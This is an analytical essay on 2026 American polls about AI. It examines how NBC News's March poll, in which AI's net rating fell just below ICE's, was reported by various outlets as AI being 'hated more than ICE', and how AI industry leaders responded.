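Alberto's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* collects polls up to May 2026 and concludes that every available measure points the same way. That conclusion fits its polls on data centers but is too strong for opinions of AI itself. In December 2025, 49% of Americans in Navigator Research's survey viewed AI favorably, and RMG's voters were evenly split. The later HarrisX and October Navigator results fit the claim even less well.

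Alberto's collection also includes a May poll by Politico and Public First in which 43% of adults thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 33% thought the reverse. In NBC News's March poll of registered voters, the figures were 57% and 34%. The share more worried about risks was 14 points lower in Politico's poll, more likely because that poll made it easier to take neither side than because worry fell in two months. In Politico's poll, 24% didn't choose a side, compared with 9% in NBC's.

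### What the polls agree on

AI's strong critics outnumber its strong supporters by about the same amount in four of the 2026 polls, despite their different questions:

| Poll | Question | Strongest positive answer (%) | Strongest negative answer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NBC News, March | Feelings toward AI | 5 | 22 | -17 |
| YouGov, March–April | Effects on society | 8 | 24 | -16 |
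| Fox News, April | Opinion of AI | 11 | 26 | -15 |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 2 | 17 | -15 |

The polls' figures for strong views match closely partly by luck, since "very", "strongly" and "extremely" don't mean the same thing. But people with strong views are unlikely to choose a neutral answer, so their numbers should depend less on whether a poll offers one. Most of the disagreement between polls comes from people with mild or mixed views. The positive share was 16% in one YouGov poll and 56% in the HarrisX poll. The negative share was between 45% and 57% in most polls, but 36% in the HarrisX poll.

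Republicans also viewed AI more favorably than Democrats did in every 2026 poll that gave figures for both, though the size of the gap varied. In the October poll for ABC News, 51% of Republicans and well under half of Democrats thought AI was good for society. Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI.

The age pattern is much less dependable. Voters under 35 gave AI its worst rating in the NBC News poll, and in October 65% of adults under 30 thought it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Yet in Navigator's December survey, younger Americans were more positive than older ones, and men under 55 were the most favorable group, at 63%. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z and baby boomers were about equally excited about AI, at 35% and 34%, and Generation Z was no more likely to be very concerned. A young person may enjoy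 using AI and still expect it to be bad for society or for their chances of getting a job.

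## Why "below ICE" became the headline

The comparison between AI and ICE spread from a single table in the toplines that NBC News released on Sunday 8 March 2026. The table ranks all 14 subjects by net rating, with ICE directly above AI. By the end of March, several news sites had said that AI was less popular than ICE, or that people hated it more. The wording varied between outlets, so some of these statements fit the toplines and others contradict them.

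### From "less popular" to "hated more"

Angelo wrote about the poll for Fortune the next morning, under a headline that compared AI with Iran and the Democrats. The article mentioned ICE only in its second half, where it gave ICE's ratings as 38% favorable and 56% negative, so a careful reader could see that more voters disliked ICE than disliked AI. Even the word "hate" in the headline holds up as a comparison, since about 35% of voters felt "very negative" about the Democratic Party and 40% about Iran, compared with 22% for AI.

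Futurism, a technology news site, moved ICE into the headline. Tangermann, who wrote the article on the day Anthropic sued the Pentagon, said that Americans viewed AI "even more negatively" than ICE. The article gives the net ratings for AI (-20) and ICE (-18), but it gives positive and negative shares only for AI, so readers couldn't see that ICE's negative share was ten points larger. "More negatively" is right if it means a lower net rating. Most people would probably take it to mean that more voters had a negative view of AI than of ICE, which is wrong.

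Gizmodo used "hate" in its headline and gave no figure for ICE. Barrientos's *Polling Reveals That Americans Hate AI More Than ICE* described the agency as "ICE agents conducting deportation raids", but voters had rated the agency in a question that didn't mention agents or raids.

On 16 March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* used the safer phrase "less popular" and cited AI's positive share, which is stronger evidence than the two-point gap in net ratings.

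A month later, the comparison had also shifted from AI to the AI industry. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, which appeared after 13 April, described "an industry that is less popular than ICE or Donald Trump". NBC News had asked about AI, not the companies that make it. People may view the technology and its makers differently, so the industry's rating could be higher or lower than -20. *What Is the AI Backlash?*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, departs further from the poll by claiming that "AI companies" polled worse than ICE in 2024. The NBC News series has no rating of either AI or ICE from that year.

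| Claim | AI | ICE | Does it hold? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI is less popular, by net rating | -20 | -18 | In this sample, but the gap is within the margin of error |
| AI is less popular, by positive share | 26% | 38% | Yes |
| Voters view AI more negatively, by negative share | 46% | 56% | No |
| Voters hate AI more, by "very negative" answers | 22% | 47% | No |
| The AI industry is less popular | Not asked | 38% positive | Unknown |

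The writers probably didn't mean to change the claim, since all of these phrases sound like ways to report the same result. They would mean nearly the same thing for two politicians with equally few neutral voters, but they differ in meaning here because far more voters were neutral about AI than about ICE.

Gizmodo's article also gives Trump's net approval rating as -19 while comparing feelings toward him with feelings toward AI. That figure must come from somewhere else, because in the NBC News poll his net job approval was -10 and his net rating on feelings was -12. A reader who works out AI's net rating from the shares in the article gets -20 and would conclude that Trump was one point ahead, when in the poll he was eight points ahead.

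Gizmodo also reported that a majority of voters thought neither party was dealing adequately with AI, but only 33% answered that neither would do a good job. Gizmodo may have added the 24% who thought the parties were about the same, which makes 57%, but some of that 24% may think both parties would do well.

### Other comparisons from the same table

The poll's 14 subjects make 91 possible pairs, and writers with other audiences chose different pairs to compare. On 13 March the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, compared ICE with the Democratic Party and left AI out. For readers who support Trump's immigration policy, the comparison implied that Democrats had damaged themselves by attacking an agency that had more admirers than they did.

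The Examiner's article relies on positive shares, 38% for ICE and 30% for the Democrats, which favors subjects that divide voters sharply. It also says the public views the party more negatively than the institutions the party attacks, although 52% of voters viewed the party negatively and 56% viewed ICE negatively. The article gives Trump's positive share as 42% instead of 41%.

Other results in the toplines don't fit the Examiner's picture of a party that has lost the country's support. Voters preferred a Democratic Congress to a Republican one by 50% to 44%. On the issues most important to them, 48% thought the Democrats would do better and 45% the Republicans. At least 20% of voters wanted a Democratic Congress without feeling positive about the Democratic Party. Many of them were probably Democrats unhappy with their own party, and "less popular than ICE" is a poor guide to how such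 people vote.

The Catholic press led with Leo. National Catholic Register's *NBC Poll* compared him with the other people on the list and with three earlier popes, and left out AI, ICE, Iran and the parties. This gave Catholic readers the welcome news that the first American pope was ahead of every politician. Comparing only people also avoids the difficulty of ranking a pope against a technology.

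In a column for The Blaze, a conservative site, Donald Kendal compared Leo's +34 with AI's -20 and didn't mention ICE. The comparison suited his argument about trust, in which he asked whose values AI systems embed and wanted AI companies to commit publicly to free speech, individual liberty and personal autonomy.

Two statements in the column don't match the table. Kendal wrote that voters viewed AI more negatively than every American politician and institution in the poll, soon after noting that the Democratic Party scored lower than AI. Kendal also called AI only slightly more popular than Iran's ayatollahs, but Iran was 33 points below AI, and respondents were rating the country, not its rulers.

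On 16 March, The Washington Times used AI's low rank to argue that voters were right to doubt politicians who promote data centers as a source of growth. It mentioned Iran and the Democrats first and listed ICE later, among several subjects that had scored better than AI.

Conservative writers had less reason to build a story about AI around ICE. A score just below the agency's sounds damning to readers who consider ICE brutal, but most Republicans liked ICE and wouldn't see that score as a disgrace. The articles fit this pattern, but they don't explain why they use one comparison over another, so the link to their audiences is an inference.

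### Why ICE and not Gavin Newsom

Newsom had the same net rating as ICE, so "less popular than Gavin Newsom" would have been just as accurate by that measure. Harris was only one point higher. Angelo, Tangermann, Gizmodo and Axios all compared AI with ICE and none mentioned Newsom, so AI's place in the table can't be the whole reason for the headline.

ICE made a good headline comparison because it was familiar, unpopular and the subject of a current controversy. Almost every voter could rate it, while 13% didn't know Newsom or weren't sure about him. Marist Poll's *Americans Increasingly Disapprove of ICE's Actions* reports that about two in three Americans thought ICE had gone too far in enforcing immigration laws, and nearly six in ten regarded the demonstrations against it as legitimate protests.

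The articles show that writers used ICE as a standard of unpopularity. Gizmodo introduced ICE as the subject of months of nationwide protests, and Tangermann mentioned the fatal shooting of unarmed civilians. Both details make a score below ICE's sound worse, but neither helps explain what voters think of AI. ICE's name may have attracted more readers than another name would have, but that is a guess.

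For people who follow technology news, ICE was also a familiar subject, already connected with AI. Two days after federal officers killed Alex Pretti, Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026) reported that more than 450 tech workers were pressing the industry's leaders to speak out. Two days later, Fortune (2026) covered a message in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that ICE was going too far. Gizmodo's article on the poll noted that Palantir, a data analysis company, supplied AI technology for the immigration crackdown.

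The writers also presented the result as a surprise. Gizmodo, Tangermann and Axios all used "even" in the comparison, and Tangermann called the results "shocking". The surprise was that AI rated below ICE, since evidence that Americans were wary of AI wasn't new. Fortune (2025) had reported in November that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was citing a poll in which 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83% of people in China.

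There was no earlier rating of AI, so the most obvious news in the table was how AI ranked against the other subjects. This probably helped the comparison spread, though that is inferred from the table, not from an editor's account.

The result also fit stories already in the news. Four days before the release, *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins only have themselves to blame* (Maney, 2026) held AI's leaders responsible for public alarm about the economy. Angelo, Tangermann and Gizmodo all discussed data centers and threats to jobs alongside the poll's figures. Gizmodo added AI companies' work for the Pentagon and for the immigration crackdown, and Tangermann added the use of AI to select bombing targets in Iran. The evidence for this explanation of the headline is direct, since the articles contain these stories. But the feeling question didn't ask for reasons, so the articles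 give the writers' explanations of AI's rating, not the voters'.

The midterm elections were eight months away, and Gizmodo described AI as a major battleground in them. Technology companies were spending heavily to back friendly candidates and defeat those who wanted stricter rules. Axios also connected AI's unpopularity with the elections. A rating this low was useful to anyone deciding how to campaign on AI. However, neither article quotes a candidate who used the figure, so there is less evidence that the elections drew attention to it than that ICE's notoriety did.

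### Research on how polls become news

Journalists commonly write stories about two-point gaps. In *Transforming Stability into Change*, Larsen and Fazekas (2020) studied all 487 polls of voting intentions that eight firms conducted in Denmark between the 2011 election and the 2015 campaign. They included polls that no outlet had covered, so they could compare what journalists chose with what they ignored. They found 4,147 articles about 412 of the polls. Three assistants coded 500 articles by hand, and software trained on those classified the rest.

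In 82% of the polls, no party's support had changed significantly since the same firm's previous poll. Yet 58% of the articles mentioned a gain or loss in the headline, and 86% didn't mention statistical uncertainty.

Larsen and Fazekas found that polls showing larger shifts attracted more coverage. They estimated that a poll in which 4.9% of the vote had moved between parties would produce about nine articles, compared with about six for a poll in which 1.8% had moved. In 90% of the polls within that range, no party's support had changed by more than chance could explain. Articles about larger shifts were also less likely to mention uncertainty and more likely to include quotes. A poll that shows no clear change is seldom news, and the political scientist Murray Goot, whom they quote, argued that the press "plays up differences which are otherwise insignificant because it has to".

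Angelo, Tangermann, Gizmodo, Axios, the Washington Examiner and Kendal also left out the margin of error when they covered the NBC News poll. The National Catholic Register included it, although Leo's lead was too large for it to matter much.

The Danish findings apply to the AI headline only by analogy, because they concern changes over time rather than gaps between subjects in one poll. Denmark's press is also less partisan than America's. But a rank can replace a change in a headline, since a rank can also show readers that something is higher or lower than they expected. Fazekas has since found a similar preference for change in British reporting, according to *Reporting Public Opinion*, a University of Oslo talk announcement.

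Negative wording can also attract readers. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used data from experiments in which Upworthy, a website known for viral stories, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded their clicks. The main analysis covered 12,448 of the 22,743 experiments, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

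Random assignment makes this good evidence that the words themselves caused the difference, but the effect is small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. Gizmodo's headline used "hate" twice, which at that rate would mean roughly 5% more clicks.

A website may well want those clicks, but that doesn't explain the choice of ICE, because "People hate AI even more than they hate Gavin Newsom" would have just as many negative words. Robertson and colleagues also studied readers' behavior rather than editors' intentions, so their results don't establish why Gizmodo chose its wording.

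### Answers from the industry and its critics

On 11 March, three days after the release, Altman said at an infrastructure conference in Washington that "AI is not very popular in the US right now". The investment company BlackRock held the conference. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented the appearance as a response to growing public skepticism. Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, shows that the remark was a brief part of an answer about where the United States was most vulnerable in the global AI race.

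One of Altman's worries was that American companies, scientists and government agencies might adopt AI too slowly. He listed AI's unpopularity as one obstacle, along with people blaming data centers for higher electricity prices and companies blaming AI for layoffs "whether or not it really is about AI". He knew AI was unpopular, but he mentioned neither the NBC News poll nor ICE, so he may not have been responding to the headline.

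Axios reported five days later that Altman had called AI unpopular but expected people to pay for it someday like a utility. If Axios was referring to the same event, its report combined two separate answers. Altman had compared AI to electricity and water about 20 minutes before he discussed its unpopularity, when the interviewer asked about computing power and revenue. Put together, the remarks sound more dismissive of public opinion than they do in the transcript.

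Other leaders were more worried in private. Several AI chief executives told Axios they feared that a surge of opposition to AI could lead to a movement to ban it before the 2028 election. They also disagreed about how to offer a more hopeful message.

Sacks blamed the executives for "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate large numbers of white-collar jobs, and Palantir's Alex Karp had predicted extreme disruption to society. In November, however, Fortune had reported that Sacks attributed American distrust to "propaganda money", largely from effective altruism, a movement that funds work on preventing future catastrophes.

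Axios also reported other views of the executives' warnings. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thought they were partly a way to raise money, because a company that can safely build something dangerous looks valuable to investors. Paul Keary, who runs the consulting firm Teneo, pointed out that some executives describe their concern as genuine. The NBC News poll can't show whether such warnings lowered AI's rating, because the pollsters didn't ask voters what had influenced their ratings.

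Some executives seemed not to know that AI was unpopular. In *An AI hate wave is here*, Axios reported that leaders at several top AI companies had expressed surprise in earlier conversations at the public's negative opinions. When told about the poor polling, Rahul Vohra, whose company makes an AI email assistant, said, "We don't really see that." He may have been right about his own customers, who had chosen to use an AI product. None of these exchanges was clearly about the NBC News poll, so they don't show what the industry thought of the comparison with ICE.

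The companies' public statements changed little, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Amodei again raised the possibility of a "serious employment crisis", and Altman called this "fear-based marketing". The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* reported that Altman later conceded on a podcast that the industry had not explained AI's benefits well. He thought some public skepticism of rapid change was probably healthy.

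Most of these answers treat AI's low rating as a communication problem. The New Republic agreed that the industry's messages had been tone-deaf but wanted companies to change their conduct too. Its article, published after an attack on Altman's house on 10 April, condemned the attack and listed the comparison with ICE among the signs of a wider backlash. It called on AI companies to accept meaningful regulation and give communities a real say over data centers. As an example of conduct not matching promises, it noted that OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund to share the gains from AI, while its president, Greg Brockman, had given millions to a political group that opposed state regulation of AI.
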